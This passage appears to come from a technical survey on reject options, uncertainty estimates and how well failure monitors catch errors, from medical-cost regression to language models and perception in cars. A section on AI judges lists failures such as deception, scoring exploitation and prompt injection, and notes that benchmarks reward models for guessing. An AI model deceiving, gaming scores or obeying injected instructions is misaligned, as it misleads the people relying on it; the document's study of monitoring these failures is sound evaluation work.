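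With 200 nearby examples, the system accepts a prediction only if the variance estimate is below 84% of λ. With 20, the estimate must be below 48% of λ, and with five or fewer, the system always rejects. The test protects against a bad variance estimate but doesn't check for bias in the prediction.

### Medical costs and unequal errors

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied Learn then Test to survey data on the yearly medical spending of 15,784 US households. They used half of the data to train one model to predict spending and another to predict the size of the first model's error. The system rejected a household if the predicted error was above a threshold, which they chose on 3,946 households and tested on the rest. The target was a mean squared error of at most 0.1 among accepted households, with δ = 10%. They repeated this on 100 random splits and plotted the error and the share of households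 rejected.

The 0.1 must refer to rescaled spending, because in dollars it would mean a typical error of about 30 cents. An operator would have to convert such a limit back into dollars to judge it. The proof also requires a known maximum for the loss, because otherwise a single enormous bill missing from the calibration set could push the true average over the limit.

In regression, as in classification, rejection can increase a small group's error. Shah and colleagues predicted yearly medical expenses for 1,000 people, of whom 338 were men, and rejected the predictions with the highest estimated variance. As coverage fell, the error fell for women but rose for men.

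They reproduced the effect with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average outcome is X₁ + X₂ in both groups. The variance is 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂ for the majority (90% of people) and 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂) for the minority. A model that isn't given group membership learns mostly the majority's pattern, so it accepts people with low X₂. At full coverage, both groups have a mean squared error of 0.125. As coverage approaches zero, the majority's error falls towards 0 and the minority's rises towards 0.15.

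Ranking people by X₁ alone would reduce both groups' errors to 0.075, which is better for the minority but worse for the majority. Shah and colleagues propose a criterion called monotonic selective risk, under which no group's error may rise as the threshold becomes stricter, though the groups' errors may differ. They prove that the criterion holds if people with the same internal features have the same average outcome and variance regardless of group, and the model predicts both correctly.

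To encourage such features, the method trains a separate predictor for each group on shared features. It adds a penalty when the predictor for a person's own group does better than the predictor for a randomly chosen group. The method requires people's group labels during training but not in use. The table gives mean squared error averaged over all levels of coverage, for networks with a variance output (A) and networks with a second model for residuals (B). In the crime data, the minority consists of communities where at least 20% of residents are Black.

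| Data and network | Minority: ordinary training | Minority: with penalty | Majority: ordinary training | Majority: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses, A | 0.0442 | 0.0167 | 0.0342 | 0.0207 |
| Medical expenses, B | 0.0175 | 0.0120 | 0.0129 | 0.0087 |
| Crime rates, A | 0.0345 | 0.0296 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |
| Crime rates, B | 0.0442 | 0.0375 | 0.0060 | 0.0082 |

The minority's error fell every time, but the majority's error rose on the crime data, by more than a third for B. The medical test set had only about 200 people, and the results in the first row varied widely between runs.

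### Forecasts that stop early

A forecast of the next 20 days contains 20 predictions, and a system that judged each one separately could leave gaps. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) studies three rules that avoid this. The first accepts or rejects the whole forecast, the second accepts it up to some step, and the third accepts any unbroken interval. The second and third rules add up the expected squared errors of the accepted steps, subtract a fixed credit for each of those steps, and choose the steps that give the lowest total. The table uses a credit of 4 per step, so the all-or-nothing rule accepts a four-step forecast if its expected squared errors sum to less than 16.

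| Expected squared error, steps 1 to 4 | All or nothing | Up to some step | Any interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6, 9 | Rejects all | Accepts 1–2 | Accepts 1–2 |
| 9, 5, 2, 1 | Rejects all | Rejects all | Accepts 3–4 |
| 1, 2, 6, 1 | Accepts all | Accepts all | Accepts all |

The second row could represent traffic just after a crash, when delays are hard to predict at first. In the third row, the two flexible rules accept a bad third step to reach a good fourth one.

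Stradiotti and colleagues tested the rules on 24 data sets at target coverages from 70% to 95%, using a variance output to estimate each step's expected error. The all-or-nothing rule had lower selective risk than every rival on 22 data sets, by 14% on average against two methods based on interval width and 19% against Monte Carlo dropout. The methods also trained their forecasters differently, so some of this gain may come from better forecasts. Stopping early reduced risk by another 7%, and allowing any interval reduced it by 2% more. The last gain was small because uncertainty usually grows with time, so the best interval usually starts at the first step. These gains don't help someone who needs the rejected later steps.

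### What happens as conditions change

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on shift. It tested 12 methods on seven engineering data sets at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, training and test data came from the same random split. Under soft shift, the test data were skewed towards one end of the range of a variable such as temperature. Under hard shift, they lay beyond the training range or came from a new situation, such as an engine fault absent from the training data.

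Each method gave 95% prediction intervals. The table shows how many contained the true value, a figure that the literature also calls coverage.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with a variance output | 88% | 81% | 40% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Gaussian process, whose intervals widen away from the training data | 93% | 87% | 70% |
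| Conformal intervals | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Weighted conformal intervals, accepted inputs only | 96% | 95% | 88% |

Only the last method can abstain. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, and it abstains by returning an infinite interval when too few do. With equal weights, a finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration examples, so the method often abstains when the weighted set is equivalent to only about 19 equally weighted ones.

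| Data | Rejected, random split | Rejected, soft shift | Rejected, hard shift | Accepted intervals containing the truth, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 1% | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Power-plant output | 0% | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Heating load | 0% | 54% | 100% | – |
| Yacht resistance | 31% | 76% | 100% | – |
| Ship-turbine wear | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Remaining engine life | 0% | 1% | 37% | 97% |
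| Air-quality sensor | 0% | 0% | 68% | 95% |

Under hard shift, the method rejected 85% of inputs on average. That is reasonable for the first five data sets, where the calibration data give no information about the new range, but the fallback would have to handle most inputs. On the concrete data, a third of the accepted intervals still missed the true strength, though only about eight were accepted per run. The yacht results show that a small calibration set alone can cause many rejections. In the last two data sets, the inputs looked much as before, but their relation to the right answer had changed. A method that uses only the inputs can't detect such a change, so the good results there were not guaranteed.

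The ensemble's intervals were too narrow under hard shift, but they still tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. The ensemble might therefore be useful for rejecting a fixed share of inputs. A fixed limit on the estimated error, as in the variance rule, would accept too many inputs. Lawal and colleagues didn't test either rule.

Methods based on decision trees gave no such warning, because a tree's prediction and interval stop changing beyond the training range. Two of them predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre for buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, when the true average was 25.4. Only 2% to 4% of the tree-based intervals for these buildings contained the true value.

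Calibration could also fail without any shift. When readings from the same engine appeared in both the training and calibration sets, the share of intervals containing the true value for new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points. The model had been trained on those engines, so its errors on the calibration set were smaller than its errors on new engines.

For the air-quality sensor, the Gaussian process's intervals contained the true value at least 93% of the time on held-out hours before December, but only 69% to 74% of the time in each month from December to March. Nothing in the earlier data indicated that this drop was coming. Across all the data sets, intervals missed the true value most often where prediction errors had grown most, so even a few reference measurements in December could have revealed the problem.

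## Language models that decline to answer

Free text is harder to mark than a predicted quantity, which can be checked against a reference measurement, because a question can have many correct answers. For example, "1969" and "in the late 1960s" may both be right, and so may many sentences that contain either. A language model also has no fixed list of answers to choose from. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its softmax probabilities are for the next token, not the whole answer.

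Researchers often use another program to judge whether an answer is correct. Such judges can disagree even about whether a model answered at all. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that followed the same instructions to mark the same responses to questions a model should have declined. One judge marked 97% of the responses as failures to decline, and the other marked 47%. Their agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The stricter judge typically counted openly hedged responses as failures, such as one noting that there was no scientific consensus.

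The meaning of "in-distribution" is also unclear for a model trained on much of the web. A question about a stranger's birthday has a familiar form, but the date may have appeared in the training text only once, or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on the error rate for such facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, and the form of the questions does not show which ones.

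### Confidence signals for text

Token probability is the signal that takes the least computation. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. Long answers score low on this measure. Twenty tokens at 95% each give 36%, while two tokens at 80% each give 64%. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead ranks the long answer higher, but it doesn't account for the many ways an answer can be worded. If a model always gives the same fact but has ten equally likely ways of stating it, each wording has a probability of only 10%. In a multiple-choice test, a developer can compare the probabilities of the options, and MSP works as it does for a classifier.

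Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids the wording problem. The developer runs the same question several times with some randomness, and a second program groups the answers that mean the same thing. The simplest version of semantic entropy is the entropy of each group's share of the samples. Suppose ten samples are all worded differently, but six give the date as 1912, three as 1915 and one as 1908. The entropy of the ten distinct wordings is 2.30, but the semantic entropy is 0.90.

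Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree works for errors that vary from run to run. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Agreement is less useful for detecting mistakes that repeat. When they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, although the correct answer is 1.

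A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. A related score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. Stated confidence can be far too high. In Guo and colleagues' data, Olmo-3-7B answered 102 of 298 questions incorrectly while stating at least 80% confidence, including an addition problem for which it stated 99%.

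The last kind of signal comes from a second model. One option is a probe, a small model that predicts failures from the language model's internal activations, much as ConfidNet does from a classifier's features. Another option is to check the answer against evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses a language model to split a scientific claim or question into conditions and mark the critical ones. Another model, trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence. A condition's margin is its highest probability of support minus its highest probability of contradiction. The confidence score is the largest absolute margin among the critical conditions.

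That choice can hide a gap in the evidence. If one critical condition has a margin of 0.9 and another has 0, the system can answer yes with a score of 0.9, although the evidence doesn't settle the second condition. The smallest margin would be a safer score for a yes answer.

### Recent measurements

Several studies measured how well such signals separate right answers from wrong ones. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compared many scores on the same task. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) changed how semantic entropy groups the samples and averaged the results over 18 combinations of model and data set. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) tested two older models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *U-Space* (2026) tested newer open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1) on trivia, olympiad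 mathematics and two sets of hard exam questions.

| Signal | Study | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | *The Origins of Stochasticity* | 0.69 |
| Number of distinct meanings among samples | *The Origins of Stochasticity* | 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy, usual grouping | *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, grouping by factual equivalence | *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* | 0.73 |
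| Semantic entropy, questions about a passage | Lin and Dong | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| MSP, medical multiple choice | Lin and Dong | 0.72 and 0.76 |
| Length of the response | *U-Space* | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Figures are comparable only within the same study. Most of the figures are well below what MSP usually achieves on familiar images. Agreement among samples did much better than token probability in the first study, but one score that combines agreement with the model's assessment of its answer reached only 0.65.

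Response length alone predicted errors fairly well, probably because models write more when a question is hard. Another score with an AUROC of 0.70 on such questions may therefore reflect little more than their difficulty. P(True) was close to chance on Gemma 4 and Magistral 1.1, and no existing score was best across all models and measures. These results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

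### Why models guess

A developer can train a language model to reply "I don't know" instead of filtering its answers afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Suppose a model is sure of 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance on each of the others. Declining those 40 gives 60 points, while guessing gives 70 on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer with made-up details.

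They propose stating a confidence target t in each question, with a penalty of t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with t in place of 1 − d. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, which doesn't fit its formula.) With a penalty of 3, guessing would cut the score in the example from 60 to −20.

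Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence compared with those benchmarks. Their argument shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when given no instructions about a threshold, tended to decline to answer when its confidence was below 38.6%. By the formula above, that threshold is right if a wrong answer loses 0.63 points. A user who would be harmed more than that by a wrong answer would want a higher threshold. The model did abstain more often when the researchers specified a higher one.

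### Guarantees on accepted answers

With labelled calibration questions, a developer can use these signals to limit selective risk. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* does this for mathematics problems with the help of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs:

1. A language model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the system groups equal answers such as 1/2 and 0.5.
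2. A second model translates the problem and each of the four most common answers into formal statements, and the system searches for proofs that Lean accepts.
3. The system selects the most common answer that has a proof.
4. It accepts this answer only if enough of the 32 solutions have answers with well-formed statements, enough have answers with proofs, and the selected answer is far enough ahead of its most common unproved rival.

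The fourth step is needed because the proof may prove the wrong statement. For one problem whose answer was 129, the formal statement was only that some number above 125 equals 129. The researchers estimated that about 43% of the proofs captured the actual problem, based on one person's hand check of 45 examples. The selected answer was right 96% of the time when answers with proofs made up at least 75% of the solutions, and 20% of the time when they made up less than 25%, though only about ten problems with a proof fell in that lower range.

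The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, at most 15% of accepted answers are wrong. It is finite-sample, meaning that it holds with the system's 151 calibration problems and doesn't require unlimited data. With the first translation model, 28% of problems had any proof, and no combination of thresholds passed in any of 20 random splits after correction for testing all 125 combinations. A model specialised in proofs raised that share to 79%, and thresholds passed in 17 of the splits. The system then accepted about 48% of problems and got 98% of those right. But a rule that used only the first model's confidence accepted 89% of problems and got 97% of those right, so the proofs added little here.

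Calibration compares the accepted answers with known reference answers, so a wrong answer counts as an error even if a misleading proof supports it. Such proofs can reduce coverage, but they don't break the guarantee. Marking mistakes are more serious because the guarantee limits only the rate of answers marked wrong. For questions about a passage, Lin and Dong count an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by F1, is at least 0.5. This rule accepts "he was not guilty" when the reference is "he was guilty" (F1 of 0.86), but rejects "physician" when the reference is "doctor" (F1 of 0). If 5% of accepted answers are wrong but pass the marking, a 15% limit allows a true error rate of up to 20%.

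Lin and Dong's guarantee is also weaker because it is asymptotic. It limits the error rate among accepted answers only as the calibration set grows to infinity, not for a set of any particular size. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 15% limit, the measured error rate exceeded the limit in 13% of random splits for the passage questions and 8% for the medical ones. With 100 calibration questions, it did so in 26% and 20% of splits.

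Their published rule has another problem. It ranks calibration answers by confidence, then adds 0.85 for each error and subtracts 0.15 for each correct answer. A threshold passes only if the total is about −0.85 or lower at that threshold and at every stricter one. But the strictest threshold may accept a single answer, which can't bring the total below −0.15. So no threshold can pass unless at least six answers tie for the highest confidence. Such ties are common with semantic entropy, which is zero whenever all samples agree, but less likely with the multiple-choice scores. The experiments on medical questions may therefore have used a different version of the rule.

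### When confidence points the wrong way

Guo and colleagues used Jev, the commercial model from Brom's experiments, to detect ten kinds of failure in the outputs of other AI models. Jev answers a yes-or-no question with the probability of yes, not with text, and its confidence is how far that probability is from 50%. On the median benchmark, keeping only the more confident half of its decisions raised accuracy from 79% to 93%. But they also found a case where its confident decisions were right less often than its doubtful ones. The table shows how well confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones for five kinds of failure.

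| Failure that Jev had to detect | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exploiting the way a task is scored | 0.878 |
| Complying with a harmful request | 0.846 |
| Deception | 0.807 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 0.575 |
| Social bias | 0.355 |

On social bias, every decision in the most confident tenth was wrong. The data were pairs of texts that differed in the gender or race of the person described, such as reference letters for John and for Emily. A language model had labelled a pair as biased if the texts differed in a stereotyped way, and about 90% of the pairs had this label. But Jev was asked whether the AI model was misbehaving. A slight difference in tone between two friendly letters hardly seems like misbehaviour, and Jev's average probability of yes was only 35%.

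If three pairs with the "biased" label get probabilities of 5%, 30% and 60%, a cut-off at 50% makes the first two decisions wrong and the third right. The first decision has the highest confidence because its probability is furthest from 50%, and the third, the only correct one, has the lowest. Jev's confidence was about the question it received. The label was nearly always yes, so the more clearly Jev answered no, the more certain it was to contradict the label.

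The probabilities were still informative. In the two collections with enough unbiased pairs to test, biased pairs tended to get higher probabilities, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.89. A lower cut-off would correct many of the errors, but the cut-offs that Guo and colleagues fitted did no better than calling every pair biased. The labels in one collection were also of little use, because the prompt had told the model to make clear which person was more competent, so almost every pair was bound to show a difference.

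Another of their tests, on prompt injection, supports this explanation. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in the material a model is processing. The official label counted a failure only if the model followed the hidden instruction and solved the hidden task correctly. Jev's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.23 against that label. When Guo and colleagues relabelled the outputs by whether the model had followed the instruction, the AUROC was 0.98, although only 7 of the 300 outputs were negative.

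Pooling the results hid the reversal on social bias. Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 across all ten kinds of failure, which would have given an operator no reason to suspect that it was reversed for one of them. Finding the reversal required labelled examples of each kind, scored separately.

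## Estimating the chance that an error is caught

Any claim about how many errors a reject option catches needs labelled errors, as did the test that exposed Jev's reversed confidence. Developers often report selective risk instead, but it can be low even when the reject option is weak, as in the first section's example.

### From selective risk to detection probability

Let e be the classifier's error rate on all inputs, c the coverage and r the selective risk. The silent-failure rate is rc, so the rule misses a share rc/e of the errors, and

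detection probability = 1 − rc / e

For the second classifier in the first section, this gives 1 − 0.6% / 1%, or 40%, as before.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment, which tested their threshold search, shows how much the limit on selective risk matters. Their network misclassified 6.46% of the images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the figures they report.

| Limit on selective risk | Selective risk, test | Coverage, test | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
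|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% | 89% | 17% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% | 64% | 7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% | 28% | 2% |
| 6% | 5.72% | 97.8% | 13% | 1% |

With the 5% limit, the rule missed about seven in ten errors, because the network's error rate was already close to 5% and the rule had to catch only a few errors to meet the limit. The percentages are approximate because the 6.46% error rate comes from all 10,000 images and the test used half of them.

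Detection probability falls when r or c rises and when e falls. A lower bound on it therefore requires an upper bound on r, an upper bound on c and a lower bound on e that hold simultaneously. A guarantee on selective risk provides only the bound on r. The bound on e is easy to overlook because designers normally use safety tests to show that the error rate is low, and here they have to show that it isn't too low.

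A simpler approach is to count silent failures and bound rc as a single quantity. The first row of the table has about 36 silent failures and 323 errors among 5,000 test images. The silent-failure rate is at most 1.0% and the error rate is at least 5.8%, each with 97.5% confidence. The detection probability is therefore at least 83%, with 95% confidence overall.

### Counting errors directly

A direct count gives a slightly better bound. The designer fixes the threshold, collects errors that were not used to choose it, and counts how many the rule rejects. If the errors are independent, the exact binomial bound applies to this count. In the same example, the rule rejected about 287 of 323 errors, which supports a detection probability of at least 85% with 95% confidence.

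If the rule catches all n errors in a test, the 95% lower confidence bound L on the chance that it catches an error satisfies Lⁿ = 0.05. The table shows how many errors a test needs at this confidence level.

| Detection probability to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Finding these numbers of errors requires labelling many more inputs. A classifier with a 6.46% error rate makes 299 errors on about 4,600 inputs. At an error rate of 0.2%, it takes about 150,000 inputs on average to find 299 errors, and about 165,000 to be 95% sure of finding that many. It therefore takes more labelled inputs to show that a reject option works when the classifier is more accurate. Labelling only the rejected inputs wouldn't help, because the errors it misses are among the accepted ones.

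Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) present a method in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that needs fewer examples but gives a weaker guarantee. They note that catching 30 out of 30 dangerous situations doesn't show with high confidence that a warning system's miss rate is below 5%. By the exact bound, the miss rate could be as high as 9.5%.

Their method uses the dangerous situations to set the threshold. Suppose the threshold is just strict enough to flag all 30. As in conformal risk control, the next dangerous situation is equally likely to take any of 31 places in the ranking. The system misses it only if it looks safer than all 30 others, which has a chance of 1/31, or 3.2%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the same minimum, 1/(N + 1) for N unsafe examples.

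The 3.2% is an average over possible sets of 30 situations, and about 21% of such sets would give a threshold with a true miss rate above 5%. Misses can also be correlated. Luo and colleagues argue that the guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, better than a company with a large fleet, which could suffer several misses at once.

### Detection probability in a safety argument

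*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how detection probability can contribute to an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Its invented example is a car component that recognises stop signs in Germany. Only a missed stop sign counts as a failure, and it violates safety only if the component also gives no warning. The designer must show, with 99.99% confidence, that the rate of such violations is at most 0.2%.

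Apart from a negligible term, their formula is

rate of violations ≤ p(1 − q)(1 − D) + q

Here p is an upper bound on the failure rate from testing, q is the share of uses outside the intended conditions, and D is a lower bound on the detection probability. The formula assumes that every use outside those conditions ends in a violation. Because D comes from the model's own failures, the formula doesn't assume that model and detector fail independently.

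The table adds one consideration at a time.

| Consideration | Highest acceptable bound on the failure rate in testing |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses are outside the intended conditions | 0.15% |
| The component detects at least 30% of its failures | 0.21% |
| A GPS check catches about half of the uses outside those conditions | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

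The 30% comes from a test in which the component detects 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%. The lower bound on the detection rate is about 30% at 99.99% confidence and would be about 37% at 95% confidence.

Even with this detector, the example's figures don't meet the target. With 200 failures on 100,000 images, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.26%, above the 0.21% that the argument allows once it includes detection. Up to 70% of failures may go undetected, which gives a bound of 0.18% on the rate of undetected failures. Counting the 115 undetected failures directly gives a tighter bound of 0.16%, but adding the 0.05% for other conditions still brings the total to just over 0.2%. A designer who needs only the rate of undetected failures should therefore count them directly. A separate detection probability is more useful if the failure rate may change while the kinds of failure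 stay the same.

Wrong labels matter because Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which each one hides a failure. Wrong labels can also distort the detection probability in either direction. If the model makes the same mistake as the annotator, a confident error is not counted, so the estimate is too high. If only the label is wrong, a correct and confident output is counted as a missed error, so the estimate is too low. Rechecking the apparent errors corrects only the second problem.

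### Uncertainty wrappers

One way to detect failures in such an argument is an uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced. It estimates the chance of an error from the conditions in which the model is working, without looking inside the model. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe the steps:

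1. Designers list factors that could make an input harder, such as rain, distance or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one.
2. A decision tree uses these factors to divide inputs into groups with similar error rates.
3. On separate calibration data, the designers count the errors in each group and compute an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence.
4. A further check, for example of the GPS position, estimates whether the model is being used outside its intended conditions.
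5. In use, the wrapper finds the group for each input and combines its bound with the result of the further check.

The size of each group limits how low its bound can be. With 200 calibration examples and no errors, the bound is 3.4% at 99.9% confidence. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) used 99% confidence and allowed groups of only 50 examples for some types of cell. At that confidence, the lowest possible bound for a group of 50 is 8.8%.

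*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested a wrapper on German traffic signs. As a car approached a sign, the system took a majority vote over the labels for up to ten images, which reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. The wrapper also used the consistency of those labels. It put 65.9% of cases in the group with the lowest upper bound on the error rate, which was 0.72% at 99.9% confidence.

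By the identity above, a reject option that accepted only that group would catch at least 1 − (0.0072 × 0.659) / 0.0557, or about 91%, of the errors, if the measured coverage and error rate are exact. It would also withhold about 30% of the correct outputs. The confidence is probably overstated, because the roughly 110,000 calibration images came from only 392 original image series, which the researchers altered to simulate different weather and camera faults.

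Estimates can also jump at the boundary between groups. If the tree splits at 15 metres, pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres can get very different estimates. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but all five methods were slower and harder to interpret. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) found that the wrapper gave more reliable error estimates for single outputs than conformal prediction, which was designed instead to return sets that contain the right answer.

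### Which errors to count

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a monitor for a pedestrian detector in a simulated car. The monitor checked whether the detector found a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames in which the pedestrian was within 30 metres in front of the car. The detector failed this requirement in 31 of 100 runs made difficult by rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures.

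The observed detection rate is 93.5%, but its lower bound at 95% confidence is only about 81%. Yang and Wang calculate an exact interval for the false alarm rate, having seen no false alarms in 100 easy runs, but they don't calculate one for the detection rate.

The result also depends on what counted as a failure. A failure was a breach of the same rule that the monitor checked, so a phantom pedestrian wouldn't have counted. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. If such mistakes made up a larger share of failures on real roads, the monitor would catch a smaller share of all failures.

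Many errors are harmless, and a monitor may catch those more easily than the critical ones. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector found five objects and missed four, two of which were critical to safety. A monitor that flagged only the two harmless misses would have a detection probability of 50% for all misses and zero for critical ones. Estimating the probability from critical errors alone avoids this problem but leaves a smaller sample. In the driving data described earlier, 65% to 93% of errors were below the threshold for a critical error. At those rates, 299 errors would include only about 21 to 105 critical ones.

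A pooled count can also hide poor detection in one situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector that found 65% of people in a large set of driving images but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. These figures are for the detector, but a monitor's detection probability can vary across situations in the same way. To support 90% detection in each situation, a designer needs at least 29 errors from each.

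Evaluations on video must also choose whether to count frames or events. Kaul and colleagues analysed a recording in which a phantom object stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds, or 39 frames. A monitor that flagged all 39 would have caught one event, not 39 independent errors. Groß and colleagues found that treating errors in successive images as independent made their estimates far too confident, because rain or dirt on the lens affects the whole series. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the recording as the unit for its main comparisons, and its early-warning test has only 86 unsafe events. If a monitor caught all 86, and the events were independent, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it detects at least 96.6% of such events.

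Events also correspond more closely to harm. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for perception in automated driving, gives an example in which repeated errors in an oncoming vehicle's position lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle in more than about 75% of frames did not further reduce collisions, and that the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

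But counting events can make a bad monitor look good. A monitor that flags 10% of frames at random would flag at least one frame in 98% of 39-frame events. An event should therefore count as caught only if the alarm comes early enough to prevent harm, and the results should include how often the monitor raises an alarm during safe stretches of similar length.

Natural errors may be too rare for any of these counts, so some researchers insert faults deliberately. *CatchBench* (2026), a test of methods for catching failures by AI agents, does this because no large labelled collection of real failures exists. It also checks whether a simple detector can find the faults from traces left by the insertion, which would make the test too easy.

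Injected faults can also be harder to diagnose than natural ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested AI agents that look for the cause of faults in data-processing systems. The best model's first answer was right for 43% of injected faults and 70% of real incidents, but there were only ten real incidents, and they shared no fault types with the injected ones. Injected faults can reveal a monitor's weaknesses, but the share of them it catches doesn't estimate its chance of catching a natural error.

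### Thresholds chosen on known threats

A designer also has to decide which errors to use when setting the threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared four options for 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image collections, two types of network and four confidence scores, including MSP and Mahalanobis distance. They tested each monitor on familiar images mixed with one of nine threats, which were new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks like those in Guérin and colleagues' study. They set the threshold using either familiar images alone or familiar images plus one of three sets of threats: the threat in the test, the other eight, or all nine.

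Thresholds worked best when the designer had examples of only the threat being tested. Adding examples of the other eight threats made the results worse, and statistically no different from the results with those eight alone, probably because the relevant examples were a small part of the mix.

If the threat was unknown, familiar images alone were the better choice, provided the designer chose the threshold by the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the detection probability and the share of correct outputs accepted. Choosing by F1 was risky because the resulting threshold rejected every test input in 116 of 864 experiments. Balancing the numbers of errors and correct outputs reduced this problem. Balanced F1 caught more errors than the g-mean but also rejected more correct outputs.

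The main results of Dang and colleagues show that testing on the kind of threat used to set the threshold overestimates detection of other threats. This happens even with fresh test images, because the threshold already suits that threat. Dang and colleagues compare the methods by rank and statistical significance, so their main results don't show how much the detection probability falls when the threat is unknown. A designer who expects unforeseen threats should therefore keep some kinds of failure out of threshold selection entirely and report the detection probability for each separately.

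## Shared blind spots, retraining and what follows a rejection

A detection probability applies to one detector, one model version and one set of errors. It may not hold in the deployed system if the mix of errors has changed since the test, and it is easy to overestimate if the detector and the model fail on the same inputs. Even a detected error can lead to harm if the fallback is unsafe or comes too late.

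### When model and detector fail together

Suppose a car has two networks that look for pedestrians, and it brakes if either finds one. In tests with 100,000 pedestrians, each network misses 1%. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss the same pedestrian in about 0.01% of cases (1% × 1%), or 10 pedestrians. But suppose 2,000 of the pedestrians are in darkness, where each network misses 40%.

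| | Darkness | Daylight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| First network misses | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Second network misses | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Both miss | 320 | Fewer than 1 | About 320 |

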